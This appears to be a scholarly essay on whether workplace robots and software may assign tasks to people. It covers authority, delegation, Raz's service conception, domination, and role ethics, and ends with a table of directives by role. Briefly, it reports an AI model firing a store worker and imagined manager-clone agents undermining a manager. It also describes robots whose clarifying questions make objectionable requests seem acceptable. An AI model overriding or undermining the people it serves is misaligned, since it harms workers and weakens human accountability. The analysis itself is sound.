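# Whether workplace robots should give tasks to people, and how supervisory roles limit them

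## What it means for a robot to give a worker a task

Machines at work now direct people as well as help them. Robots lead warehouse staff from shelf to shelf, and software decides who works on Saturday. Research by philosophers of authority, labour researchers and specialists in human–robot interaction (the study of how people and robots deal with each other) bears on when a machine should do this. In an example from robotics research, someone in an office asks a robot, "Can you tell Riley to take out the trash?" The robot declines because Riley is its supervisor and a good subordinate does not give commands to a supervisor. Wen, Han and Williams wrote the software that generates this refusal and filmed the exchange for an experiment reported in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*.

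On this account, the robot lacks the standing to assign Riley the job of taking out the trash, even though Riley could reasonably do it and a colleague could reasonably mention that the bin is full. But the script leaves out who is asking. If the speaker is Riley's manager, it is hard to see what would be wrong with the robot passing the message on, as a junior assistant might. If Riley were the robot's subordinate, the rule about supervisors would not apply. That case raises the larger issue of whether a robot should ever hold a position that involves assigning work to people, and what that position would let it do.

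### Kinds of directive

The word "tell" in the Riley case could cover several things the robot might say to Riley about the trash. All of them are directives, meaning utterances intended to get someone to do something, but they differ in what they change for the person who hears them.

Suppose a robot in a warehouse says to a packer, "Pack the Leeds shipment before lunch." If this is an order, it purports to bind the packer, who now needs a reason to do something else first. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, the philosopher David Owens defines a command as communicating an intention to put the hearer under an obligation by that very communication. A bank robber who says "hand over the money" uses the same grammar but doesn't claim to put anyone under an obligation. Owens classes this as a request with a threat attached.

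"Could you hold this door while I bring the trolley through?" is a request. It gives the worker a new reason to help, but leaves the worker free to weigh that reason and say no. Sometimes a person does have a duty to agree, as loyalty may require when a friend asks for help moving house, but that duty comes from the friendship and how much the help matters, not from the friend declaring it. At work, requests and orders are harder to tell apart, because a boss who could give an order often prefers to ask, while keeping the authority to insist. Owens observes that employers find this ambiguity useful. A robot whose screen reads "please proceed to aisle 12" may therefore be giving an order, despite the polite wording.

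A robot gives advice, by contrast, when it suggests emptying the lower shelf first to spare the picker's back. It is offering a judgement about what the picker would be wise to do, so ignoring it may be foolish but is not insubordinate. Owens gives the example of a doctor, who can press her advice and may even point out that the patient has a duty to follow it, but cannot order the patient to do so unless both of them are in the army.

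A reminder ("your forklift check is due at three") points to an existing duty without adding a new one, so if the check is not due, the worker owes nothing. A warning tells the hearer about a danger, and the hearer acts on it out of their own interest in avoiding harm. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) works through a kitchen case in which a robot brings someone a knife. The software compared the plan with stored scenes and found that it most resembled an attack from behind with a baseball bat. When the researchers changed the plan so that the robot spoke up before approaching, the closest match became a cook calling out while passing behind colleagues with a hot saucepan, and the software accepted the plan. Few people would object to a robot giving such a warning, whatever its rank.

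A robot may also relay someone else's order, as in "Dana wants the returns sorted by five." Any duty here comes from Dana, but the worker may wonder whether Dana really said it and whether the robot has changed it. These doubts grow as the order passes through more intermediaries. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), which argues that AI agents should leave authority over commitments and priorities with their users, extends the worry to robots, whose work could gradually turn towards purposes that nobody authorised as requests pass from device to device. A worker at the end of such a chain would hear what sounds like a relayed order, though no person had given it.

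Orders and requests also differ in who answers for the result, and Owens thinks this is the fundamental difference. Suppose an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car. If the confiscation proves pointless, the owner should complain to the officer, who took responsibility for it by giving the order. If the officer had only asked, they would share the blame. Even under an order, the soldier has to check that it is genuine and within the officer's authority, and still answers for whatever it left open, such as which car to take. Some philosophers doubt that giving an order can shift blame in this way, since blame depends on what a person knew and intended. Owens replies that the soldier does have to answer for the act, but that "ask the officer" can be an adequate answer.

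That answer no longer works when a robot takes the officer's place. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) reports general agreement that AI systems are not moral agents, so nobody can hold them morally accountable for what they do. If a packer sends the wrong shipment on a robot's order, the packer cannot pass the complaint to the robot. Unless a person or a firm takes responsibility for the order, the packer has to answer the complaint.

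### Norms and roles

The refusal in the office is based on a norm, a shared rule about how to behave. Sarathy and colleagues describe social and moral norms as prescribing what is obligatory, permitted, prohibited or optional. Logicians mark the main cases with deontic operators: O for obligatory, P for permitted and F for forbidden. In a warehouse, a robot might be obligated to stop when a person steps into its path, permitted to remind a picker of a deadline, and forbidden to send anyone into a closed aisle.

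Some norms apply to everyone in a place, but a role norm applies because of the relationship between two particular parties. Wen and colleagues, who draw on the Confucian idea that moral duties come from one's relationships, build each role norm from an action, the circumstances in which the norm holds, the relationship between the parties, and one of the three operators. In their rule about Riley, the operator is F, the action is giving commands, the circumstance is the workplace, and the relationship is subordinate to supervisor.

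A role describes how two parties relate, so one robot can be Riley's subordinate and Sam's teammate on the same morning. A supervisor may assign work to a subordinate and change the assignment during the day. Owens illustrates the power to change assignments by comparing a chauffeur, whose employer can give new instructions halfway home, with a cab driver, who has only agreed to make a trip. The subordinate should carry out the supervisor's instructions, within limits. Human subordinates, for example, are often expected to question or even refuse an illegal or unethical order. Teammates have no general power to assign work to each other, but they owe each other consideration. In the teammate case that Wen and colleagues filmed, someone asks the robot to fetch Sam's toolbox while Sam is using it, and the robot refuses.

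A permission (P) for a robot to tell pickers where to go next means only that the robot breaks no rule by telling them. No rule about the robot's own conduct can determine whether the pickers then have a duty to go.

### Authority, persuasion and compliance

Political philosophers make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised October 2025) separates being justified in issuing and enforcing directives from having the power to impose duties by issuing them. From here on, "authority" means the second, the standing to create a duty in someone by telling them to act. The entry is about states, but most of its concepts also apply to workplaces.

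Most theorists agree that a legitimate authority's directives give reasons that do not depend on their content. A worker has a reason to do a task because the right source assigned it, and would have had the same kind of reason to do a different task if that source had assigned it instead. Joseph Raz, whose account is the most influential, adds that such a directive excludes some competing reasons. For example, if a manager has authority over employees' duties at work, the manager's instruction overrides a worker's view that another job would be more efficient. It may not override the worker's concern that the job is dangerous or immoral, because the manager's authority does not extend that far. Even a robot with a sound claim to direct people would have limits of this kind on its authority.

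A robot can persuade a worker without having any authority over them. If it explains why the Leeds shipment is urgent and convinces the packer, it has not given an order. Researchers have found many other factors that make people more willing to comply with a robot, and *A Matter of Height* (2025) lists the robot's emotional behaviour, social role, persuasion strategy and appearance among them. None of these factors affects whether the person had a duty to comply.

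Compliance is doing what was ordered, for whatever reason. The packer may comply because the order came from the right source, which is what Owens means by obedience. But the packer may also have planned to pack that shipment anyway, or may want to avoid an argument, or may think someone is keeping count. These reasons all produce the same behavior, which matters when interpreting the evidence on robots. *Can robots be managers, too?*, by James Young and Derek Cormier for the World Economic Forum, describes an experiment in which 46% of participants went on renaming files for 80 minutes because a small robot kept insisting, although the researchers had told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. Under those terms, the robot's order could not bind them. High compliance therefore doesn't prove that a robot has authority, nor does a worker ignoring a robot prove that it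 has none.

### How machines direct people now

Warehouses are the clearest physical example of robots giving workers tasks. *How AMRs work in real warehouse operations*, a guide from Brightpick, which sells autonomous mobile robots (AMRs), describes "directed picking", in which the robot carries the containers, guides a human picker through the aisles and tells the picker what to take and from where. The picker reaches for the items and lifts them. Locus Robotics, another maker, advertises robots that "actively direct workers" to their next picking location. These operations are large; by the logistics firm DHL's count, a recent 100 million picks with Locus's robots took 154 days.

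INFORMS's *Finding the Best Ways for Humans and Robots to Work Together* (2026), a summary of a simulation study, describes two ways warehouses commonly pair pickers with robots. A picker may stay with one robot until an order is complete, or switch among several robots in what the researchers call a swarm. In more than 12,000 simulated scenarios, the swarm generally processed more orders, but fixed pairs did better where robots were few, orders were large, and people and robots moved at similar speeds. The study measured throughput and did not examine authority, but the swarm makes it harder to think of any one robot as a picker's supervisor. If anything supervises the picker, it is the system that runs all the robots.

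Software without a body directs far more people than robots do. In a survey published in 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, questioned over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. Adoption of tools for instruction, which include those that allocate schedules or activities, assign clients and issue task instructions, averaged 69% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 25% in Japan. The survey defines these tools broadly, and many of them involve no AI.

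Surveys of workers give lower numbers than surveys of firms. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that 24% of EU workers have their working time allocated automatically through digital devices. *Data from the AIM-WORK survey* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes the survey programme behind such figures as representative of every member state. Much of the gap probably arises because a firm counts as an adopter if it has a single tool, even one that affects few of its staff.

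These programs usually just display a rota, but a workplace can turn a recommendation into an order by the way it treats people who decline it. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who work with such systems. Radiologists and physicians in the study overrode diagnostic software as a normal part of the job, so its output functioned as advice. In five other cases, including two crew members at a chain whose software assigned them to stations, people had to explain departing from the system's output but not following it. A recruiting director likewise said that anyone who disagreed with a recommendation tool had to explain themselves to the team. Having to justify a departure very nearly meets the definition of an order used here, even though the software's output wasn't phrased as a command. Five cases cannot show how common this is.

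A few firms have gone further and given an AI system the manager's job. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude managed the staff at a San Francisco store.

### What a body and a voice add

People respond differently to a robot that says "take this to aisle 12" than to a phone that displays the same words, though both may be relaying the same line from the same database. In *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, Jackson and Williams collect evidence that people behave socially even towards robot vacuum cleaners, and that they expect more social awareness from a robot that talks than from a mute one, whether or not it has any. Jackson and Williams call this perceived agency and take no position on whether the robot is really an agent. They argue that people also judge driverless cars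 morally, but that these cars influence other people's norms only incidentally, while a talking robot can do so actively through what it asks for and refuses.

A robot can imply that it is willing to carry out a request just by asking what the request means. Told to break "her phone", a robot that knows of two women with phones would ask whether to break Shauna's or Leah's. It would ask even if it would never break either, because the question comes from a language module that runs before any moral check. In Jackson and Williams's experiments, participants read or watched a dialogue in which a robot asked for clarification of a morally objectionable request. They concluded that the robot was willing to carry it out, and afterwards rated the action as more permissible than they had before. In an office, a robot that replied "the kitchen bin or the one by the printer?" could similarly suggest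 that giving Riley the job was fine, and might shift the listener's view of who can give tasks to whom. Jackson and Williams attribute the effect to the robot's perceived agency, but they ran no comparison with a human speaker, so it is unclear from these experiments whether a robot's influence is stronger or weaker than a colleague's.

A robot's physical presence also matters. The restaurant workers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed could go back to their own way of doing things once the weekly inspector had left. That is probably harder when a robot is standing at the shelf, waiting for an item. A robot can also block an aisle or hit someone, so its warnings are useful in a way that a rota's never are.

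Having a physical body makes little difference to a robot's authority to assign work. Locus's robots plug into a warehouse's existing management software, and an instruction that starts there has the same authority when a robot delivers it. With a robot, as with a rota, we still have to ask who may assign the work, how far that power extends, and who is responsible for a bad assignment. If the office had used a scheduling program, and someone with no say over Riley's work had typed Riley's name beside the trash, Riley would have had just as good a reason to ignore the assignment.

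## Where the authority behind a robot's order could come from

Whoever typed Riley's name beside the trash had no say over Riley's work, so the scheduling program had no authority to pass on. Most robots that direct people at work have a better claim to authority. Suppose a warehouse robot tells a picker to leave the Leeds shipment and help unload a truck, and she asks a colleague why she has to. The colleague might answer "You don't," "Because the company says so," "Because it knows where everyone is and you don't," or "Because it's the shift lead." Philosophers have defended a version of each reply, mostly without robots in mind, and the replies differ on what a firm must do before its robot's orders bind anyone.

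### No authority without responsibility

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* compares an AI system that gives orders to a child who orders her older siblings about. The siblings may play along, but they do nothing wrong if they stop. The comparison assumes that authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility and that AI systems lack this capacity. The paper presents the argument without endorsing it.

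*Authority and Second-Personal Reasons for Acting* offers a reason why authority would require responsibility. It treats four ideas as definable only in terms of one another: the authority to make a demand, a valid demand, the reason it gives the person who receives it, and that person's accountability to someone for meeting it. On this view, anyone who demands that the picker unload the truck is also holding her answerable for doing it. A robot can display the words and log whether she went, but it cannot blame or excuse her, and she cannot hold it to account in return. An opinion piece in the science magazine Undark (2026) argues that an AI agent can simulate regret but cannot truly bear a sanction, repair the damage or ask forgiveness.

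The example of the child is less helpful than it seems because it combines two problems. She is too young to be fully responsible, and nobody has put her in charge. Suppose a parent now says, "Do what your sister tells you until I get back." If she then calls her brothers in from the street, they probably do have a duty to come in, and they will have to explain themselves to the parent if they don't. The girl has gained the parent's backing but is no more responsible than before.

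A sceptic can reply that the brothers are obeying the parent, and that the girl has no authority of her own. That seems right, but it is a narrower claim than the sceptic's original one. Even if a robot has no authority of its own, it may still deliver orders that people have a duty to follow. The example also suggests that this duty extends only as far as the original instruction. If the girl orders her brothers to hand over their pocket money, they have no duty to obey, because the parent's instruction doesn't cover it.

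### Authority borrowed from the employer

Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist of the early twentieth century, used the term "power" for the ability to change people's legal rights and duties by doing something. For example, someone who sells a bicycle ends her own right to ride it and gives the buyer that right. Philosophers call the wider idea, which covers moral duties as well as legal ones, a normative power. An employer who says "unload the truck" uses a normative power, because the order gives the employee a new duty.

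Having the power to do something is different from having permission to do it. If a company forbids a manager to hire his cousin but he signs the contract anyway, the cousin may well have a job, because the manager had the power to hire him even without permission. A robot can be in the opposite position, with permission to direct pickers but no power to do so. This difference matters to anyone trying to write such rules in software.

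In law, according to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), the status of an authority always depends on a power-conferring norm within a particular legal system. At work, the employment contract and the firm's rules about who may instruct whom confer power in a similar way. Delegation is therefore an attractive account of robots' orders, because the employer holds the power and the robot needs no moral qualities to pass on the employer's instructions. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reaches much the same view from the study of organisations, arguing that a firm's rules can give authority to a machine's outputs even though the machine does not hold authority as a person in a post does.

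The employer usually doesn't know what the robot is telling people at any given moment, so the best explanation of the robot's authority is a standing order the employer gave on the picker's first day: "Go where the robot sends you." Each message from the robot fills in the place that the order left open. A ticket machine at a clinic works the same way. The clinic has told patients to wait for the number on their ticket, and nobody thinks the machine has power over the patients because it assigns those numbers.

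The more a robot decides for itself, the harder it is to describe its orders as a manager's. If Dana writes "sort the returns by five" and the robot repeats it, the robot has relayed Dana's order. If Dana has approved a rule that the nearest free picker unloads the truck, and the robot works out who is nearest, the order is still recognisably Dana's, since she could have looked at a map and said the same thing. But if Dana has told the robot only to keep the shift running smoothly, it might move an older picker from packing to unloading because she packs slowly. Dana has ordered the staff to obey whatever the robot says, but that is not the same as ordering this move, because nobody at the firm has considered whether slow packers should do the heavy work.

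The number of options a robot has is a poor guide to whether it is only transmitting the firm's orders. If the firm has decided that it wants the shortest safe route, a route planner may choose among millions of routes and still only transmit that decision. A robot does more than transmit when its choice depends on something that the firm has never settled and that a worker could reasonably want a person to settle, such as who should bear a risk or whose turn it is to do the worst job.

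Owens's soldier answers for the choices an order leaves open, such as which car to confiscate. When a robot makes such a choice, nobody answers for it unless the firm does. The Undark piece proposes that organisations set an "authority envelope" for each AI agent, which limits what it may do, to whom, where and with what. A firm could agree in advance to treat the robot's choices within that envelope as its own. This seems a sensible solution, provided someone at the firm would defend those choices if a picker asked.

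Accurately imitating a manager would not give a robot her authority. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) reports workshops about "manager clone agents", AI systems that stand in for a particular manager. Most of the discussion was about how clones might extend managers' authority, but some participants imagined clones undermining it. In one story, a team keeps consulting the clone while the manager is away, uncovers a series of her mistakes and gets her demoted. These scenarios are invented, but they illustrate a difficulty for delegation. If a colleague correctly guesses that Dana, a manager, wants the boxes moved, he has not passed on an order from her. Even a clone that predicted Dana perfectly would need her authorisation to speak for her on that subject.

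Talk of delegation may also hide who is in control. *Relational Norms* warns that the company providing an AI system may keep more influence over the system than it admits, while the people operating it take more than their share of the blame for failures. For example, a warehouse robot's maker might have set a default that favours speed over variety of work. The maker has no authority over the pickers, so the authority behind an order that results from that default is doubtful, even though the order comes through the employer's equipment. *From Tool to Agent* describes a related arrangement in which the AI acts as an "arbiter". Automated underwriting systems approve or refuse applications, and staff who did not make the decisions have to explain them to customers.

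A defender of delegation can say that these firms have delegated badly. The firms could review the settings, adopt them as their own and name someone who can withdraw an order. That is a good reply, but managers would then have to spend time on decisions that they bought the system to avoid.

### Authority from knowing better

Instead of mentioning the company, the picker's colleague might have pointed out that the robot tracks where everyone is. Joseph Raz bases authority on this kind of reason. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it.

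Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, sets out the main test, which Raz calls the normal justification thesis. An authority passes if a person is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting its directives as binding than by working from those reasons herself. The accompanying dependence thesis requires directives to rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them, and the pre-emption thesis holds that a directive excludes some competing reasons. Raz adds an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself.

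A scheduling robot can do quite well on the main test. Suppose it picks the better next task nine times in ten, because it tracks forty pickers and every open order, while a picker working from what she can see does so seven times in ten. If she follows the robot only when she agrees with it, she does what she would have done anyway and stays at seven. The point of pre-emption is that she can get to nine only by letting the robot's instruction replace her own view of what is most urgent. This changes when she has information the robot lacks. If she can see that a pallet has collapsed in aisle 12, the robot's average record is very weak evidence that its instruction to go there is right.

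The other conditions limit its authority. A picker has agreed to do a job, so some of the firm's aims give her reasons while she is at work, but she also has reasons to protect her back and to want a fair share of the easy tasks. A robot that raises output by giving her every heavy lift fails the dependence thesis, even if its schedule is good for the firm. She may also reasonably want to decide for herself whether to swap a shift to see her daughter's school play, even if software would decide better. On Raz's view, then, a robot could have authority over the order of her picks but not over her breaks.

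The picker also needs a way to find out that the robot passes Raz's test. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises the condition in Raz's theory that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. A picker who sees only her own route can't easily compare it with the alternatives, but her employer could collect the evidence. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) observes that in medicine, statistical studies and randomised trials can measure how accurate a machine's guidance is. Similarly, a warehouse could let pickers choose their own sequence on alternate days and show them the distances and injuries under each system. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reads Raz as restricting the theory to cases where people can judge an authority's performance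 for themselves, and argues that a radical gap in ability threatens this condition. Routing doesn't involve such a gap, since a picker knows at the end of the day how far she has walked.

The standard objection is that knowing more does not make anyone the boss. *Cognitive Comparability* notes that the philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of thinking it does the "expert/boss fallacy". The doctor in Owens's example is an expert but not a boss. *The Role of Authority* argues similarly against Raz that even if authority had a characteristic job, being able to do it would not be enough to give someone authority.

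Raz's defenders can reply that expertise alone does not meet his test, which is whether people do better by treating directives as binding. A patient can often weigh a doctor's advice and still benefit. But forty pickers in narrow aisles need a single plan, and they will lose most of its value if each of them treats it as a suggestion.

This explains why they should follow some plan, but not why they should follow this robot's. Suppose one picker has a slightly better scheduling app on her phone. Everyone would do better still by following the app, but it has no authority to send anybody to the truck. The robot differs from the app in that the firm chose it. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* makes the general point that justifying a decision does not show that the right party made it or followed a proper procedure. Competence therefore works better as a limit on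 delegation than as a substitute for it. If a firm puts a bad scheduler in charge, its staff have less reason to follow the firm's standing order.

Workers may not draw this distinction in practice. *Relational Norms* predicts that people will come to defer to AI systems that seem more competent than themselves, which would give those systems an informal authority. It imagines an AI teacher so good that pupils and parents feel its instructions would bind them even without the school's backing. However strongly they feel this, they might be wrong about where the obligation comes from.

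### Authority from holding a post

Human supervisors usually appeal to their role, such as shift lead, which everyone understands entitles them to give orders. They rarely argue that they know best. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, starts from how people act together and argues that existing robots cannot hold such roles.

On Miller's account, two movers lifting a piano onto a truck are performing a joint action. Each intentionally does a part, believing that the other is doing theirs, and both aim at the same result, which depends on both contributions. Each also correctly believes that all this is true of the other. If a robot takes one end, the piano still ends up on the truck, but the robot has no beliefs or intentions, and it has a programmed function instead of an aim. Miller calls this kind of cooperation a "joint doing". The difference matters because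 Miller takes organisations to be layers of joint action, in which each team's results combine in the work of the whole.

Miller then separates organisational roles from institutional ones. An organisational role is a position in a structure of repeated, interdependent tasks. A robot could occupy a simple one, such as moving and storing furniture in a warehouse. An institutional role, such as teacher or police officer, also carries rights and duties, many of them moral. Institutional authority is morally and institutionally legitimate power over someone for some range of tasks. People can control a robot but cannot put it under a duty, so Miller describes robots as "immune to institutional authority". A robot also could not justify its conduct to a superior, which the holder of an institutional role must be able to do.

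Miller considers a case close to the shift lead, in which a central robot coordinates three sets of military robots, and finds two obstacles to extending it to institutional posts. Robots choose only the means to ends that people have set, and they cannot act out of moral duty. They can follow a measurable stand-in for the duty, but meeting it may not fulfil the duty itself. In a warehouse, a programmer might translate "share the work fairly" as "give everyone the same number of heavy lifts", which works when everyone is fit but is unfair to someone just back from a hernia operation.

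Miller argues that institutions have to keep specifying vague ends as circumstances change, and that people at many levels take part. Shift leads in a warehouse can therefore help specify its ends, even if they don't choose the ultimate ones. When half the staff are ill, for example, somebody has to decide what "on time" now means and which customer will be let down.

Miller also argued that the robots of the day could do only specialised tasks, under precise rules, in circumscribed domains. Since then, as Perrigo reported, Claude has managed a store's human staff, a job that does not come with a precise rule for each situation. This makes it much harder to argue that machines cannot handle the variety of a supervisor's work. The argument from accountability is unaffected, because it never depended on how well the machine performs.

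Miller's argument could also seem to succeed by definition, because it builds moral duties into the idea of an institutional role. A firm could still announce that a robot is the shift lead, and the staff could go along with it. This would give the robot an organisational role and the staff a standing order to follow it. But the staff would owe their duty to the firm, and the firm would have to answer for what the robot did in the post. A robot's job title therefore doesn't seem to provide a source of authority separate from delegation.

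### What a hierarchy needs if it is to benefit both sides

An order can come from a proper source and still be part of a bad working relationship. *Relational Norms* defines hierarchy as coordination between people with unequal authority that benefits both sides, and uses a theatre director and an actor to illustrate its four conditions. Both people must have a stake in the outcome, and each must be suited to their position. The subordinate must carry out reasonable and ethical instructions competently and with due respect. The superior must earn trust by taking responsibility, judging well, teaching, and making good use of the subordinate's contributions.

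A machine supervisor has no stake of its own in the ordinary sense. *Relational Norms* assumes that AI systems have no welfare, so a failed shift does the machine no harm. It can still have a programmed goal. The paper gives the example of an AI supervisor designed to maximise productivity while keeping employees satisfied, and says this goal reflects the employer's own stake in keeping a productive workforce. If the employer removes employee satisfaction from the goal, the machine will have no reason to object, whereas a human shift lead who has to face the same people tomorrow probably would.

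Whether a robot suits a position depends on the position, and *Relational Norms* gives no general answer. Planning the order in which forty people pick is a promising case. Easing someone back into work after an injury is harder, because it may depend on noticing what the person would rather not say.

A good subordinate is expected to follow reasonable and ethical instructions, which implies that she may question the others. A person who takes orders from a machine can't do that if the only response the screen accepts is "done". A machine supervisor usually also has people above it, who may give it unethical orders. *Relational Norms* argues that developers ought to build ethical limits into AI subordinates, but notes that these limits typically bind the users and not the designers, who can change them. If a manager wants to cut the rest period between shifts, a human shift lead might refuse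 to draw up the rota, but a scheduling system will stop the manager only if someone has made that setting impossible for the manager to change.

A machine supervisor could meet the last condition, fitness, for some jobs, but would depend on the employer for much of the rest. It could teach well, as the imaginary AI teacher does, and keep a more accurate record of who suggested what than most managers do. It might also earn a reputation for sound judgement. But it cannot take responsibility, so a person elsewhere in the firm has to apologise when a decision goes badly.

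### Being directed by something that cannot answer

Some people feel demeaned by taking orders from a robot, even a competent one with the employer's full backing. They tend to mix up two complaints, one about power that workers cannot control and the other about not having a person give the orders.

*Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) gives the most developed account of domination in the workplace. It draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which understands freedom as the absence of domination. On the paper's definition, one party dominates another if it can interfere with the other's choices in ways the other cannot control. A small penalty on one option counts as interference, even if the worker takes that option anyway. Generous pay and kind treatment don't remove the domination, because the power to interfere remains.

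Muldoon and Raekstad argue that managers already have power over workers through their control of information, task assignment, and rewards and punishments. With algorithmic management, the firm delegates this power to a combination of software and human overseers. The studies they review of delivery and ride-hailing apps suggest that this often weakens workers' position. Software can intervene more often and in finer detail than any human manager could. The apps mostly communicate in one direction, and in one study Uber drivers did not learn a passenger's destination before accepting the trip. Muldoon and Raekstad hold that the bosses, not the algorithm, dominate workers, and that the morally relevant decision is to install the system and keep it running. This fits well with the view that a robot's authority is delegated by the firm, since a firm that is the source of an order is also the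 proper target of complaints about it. However, the studies are of gig workers, who lack many of the protections that a warehouse employee may have.

The clearest statement of the second complaint is in an article about courts, *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend the principle that those who judge others should themselves be open to being judged, as a juror is when she recognizes that she could have been the one on trial. On their view, the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. The same principle counts against robot supervisors, which will never have their own hours cut. Susienka makes a related argument about respect, that even when machine decisions are accurate and unbiased, no one bears their moral weight. Susienka has in mind life sentences and refusals of life-saving treatment. Being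 sent to unload a truck is far less serious, although being dismissed might come closer.

*Freedom under algorithms* (2025) describes a courier's first shift for Amazon Flex. The courier was sent into central London and, as it got late, decided to take a dozen or so parcels back to the depot instead of ringing people's doorbells. An apparently automated email the next day said that Amazon expected couriers to try to deliver every parcel. The courier wrote back to explain, asking for some slack on a first day, and got much the same answer. The article argues that a human manager would have known the unwritten rule about first days, and that the courier could have counted on this when deciding what to do. The example is telling, but it is only one courier's experience, and plenty of human managers send similar emails.

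Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, gives probably the best reply to the demand for a vulnerable judge. Reversing roles is valuable because it serves other ends, and a system with AI judges might achieve those ends by different means. At work, they presumably include restraint in the use of power and a fair hearing for those subject to it. A worker who takes orders from a robot could have both if she could bring a complaint to a person with the time to listen and the power to reverse the order. Pickers don't usually get to judge their human managers either, so a strict demand for reversible roles would also rule out most ordinary management.

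Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, challenges the argument that even a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate people and make them unfree, because they could not control its power over them. Luck points out that, by the same reasoning, people should not want a perfectly good God to exist, and anyone who rejects that conclusion has to give up one of the premises. This is a real difficulty for the general theory, but it does little to answer the complaint about domination in a warehouse, where neither the scheduler nor the people who can change its settings are perfectly good.

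Muldoon and Raekstad propose changing who controls the software. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery cooperatives, has a dispatch system that matches couriers to orders and calculates their routes, much like those of commercial platforms. The couriers who take its instructions also own and run the cooperatives, so they can decide together what delivery times are reasonable and what the software should aim for when it assigns work.

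## How the robot's role limits whom it may direct

CoopCycle's dispatch software may tell a courier to deliver a parcel, but it has no authority to tell the cooperative's bookkeeper to deliver one, even if she is able and available. Delegated authority covers only some people and some tasks, so a robot that talks to everyone at work needs a way to determine whom it may direct and in which tasks. Some roboticists have looked for one in Confucian ethics.

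### Duties that come from relationships

A robot asked to fetch a wallet that a colleague has left on a desk could give either of two reasons for refusing. It could say that taking the wallet would be stealing, and stealing is wrong, or that the wallet belongs to its friend Sean, and a good friend would not take it. *The Confucian Matador* (Williams, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses these two answers to contrast rules that apply to everyone alike with Confucian role ethics, a modern reading of the Confucian tradition in which people's duties come from their relationships. On this reading, a word like "daughter" or "colleague" describes how one person is related to another and sets a standard for fulfilling that role well.

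Early Confucians recognised five cardinal relationships: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger siblings, ruler and minister, and friends. Williams and colleagues think that only friendship clearly applies to robots. Their replacement list keeps it and adds supervisor and subordinate, adept and novice (someone with expertise and someone without), teammates, and owner and "ownee" (a personal robot). They give an example of each, such as an employee assigning a robot a cleaning job or an astronaut doing maintenance alongside one. A robot ranks above a person in only one of the five examples, where it tutors a child and ranks higher because it knows more. As with Owens's doctor, this means the robot should be listened to, but not that it must be obeyed. None of the examples has a robot supervising an employee.

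After choosing the relationships, designers must decide whom each one covers. An owner is usually a particular person, but Williams and colleagues suggest that a service robot in a public place may have to include anyone it can identify as a customer among its supervisors. Designers then have to decide what counts as good conduct in each role.

Roles can determine who may say "move those boxes", which a rule for everyone can't do. A shift lead may say it to a packer but a new starter may not, even though the words and the results would be the same. But roles are a poor guide where rank is irrelevant. For example, nobody of any rank should send a worker to stand under a suspended load. Williams and colleagues allow for this by letting designers judge conduct within a role by its consequences or by general rules. A robot built this way would check both whether its role lets it direct this person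 and whether anyone should be told to do the task at all.

Their broader case against Western ethics is less convincing. They argue that it puts individual autonomy first and so values selfishness over attention to other people's needs. But Kant, who defended universal moral rules, thought that everyone has a duty to help others. People who aren't Confucians can also believe in role duties. In *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021) trace these duties to the Stoic philosopher Epictetus and find them in several contemporary Western writers. One of them, Tim Dare, observes that a father's duties grow out of a community's habits, while institutions design roles such as lawyer or engineer and attach duties to them. A robot's role at work is also designed, so if the robot is Riley's subordinate, Riley can ask whoever made that decision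 to explain it.

The more distinctive Confucian idea is that people become better by living their roles and relationships well. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) argue in *Confucian robot ethics* that a well-designed robot should be reliable and efficient, and should also help create a setting in which its human teammates can develop their own virtues. By this standard, a robot that divided up the work perfectly but left the crew with no reason to consider each other would partly fail.

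### What each role lets a robot say

The rule about Riley covers only orders from a subordinate to a supervisor. The table below extends it to other directives and roles. Two of its cells rest on published examples. The ban on ordering a supervisor comes from Wen and colleagues, and the warning to a teammate resembles the example of the cook with the hot saucepan in the study by Sarathy and colleagues. An asterisk marks the author's inferences from what the roles and directives mean.

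| Directive | To the robot's supervisor | To its teammate | To its subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | No. The supervisor assigns the robot's work, not the reverse. | No.* Neither assigns the other's work. | Yes,* for the people and tasks that the firm has put under it. |
| Request | Yes.* A subordinate often needs help or a decision. | Yes.* Teammates owe each other consideration. | Yes,* if the person can really refuse. |
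| Advice | Yes.* The robot may know something the supervisor doesn't. | Yes.* Shared work goes better with shared knowledge. | Yes,* if the robot makes clear that it isn't an order. |
| Reminder | Yes.* It adds no duty, so it claims no rank. | Yes.* A forgotten task may hold up both of them. | Yes.* Following up on assigned work is part of the role. |
| Warning | Yes.* Rank is no protection from a forklift. | Yes. A colleague in danger needs to know. | Yes.* Whoever assigns work should mention its dangers. |
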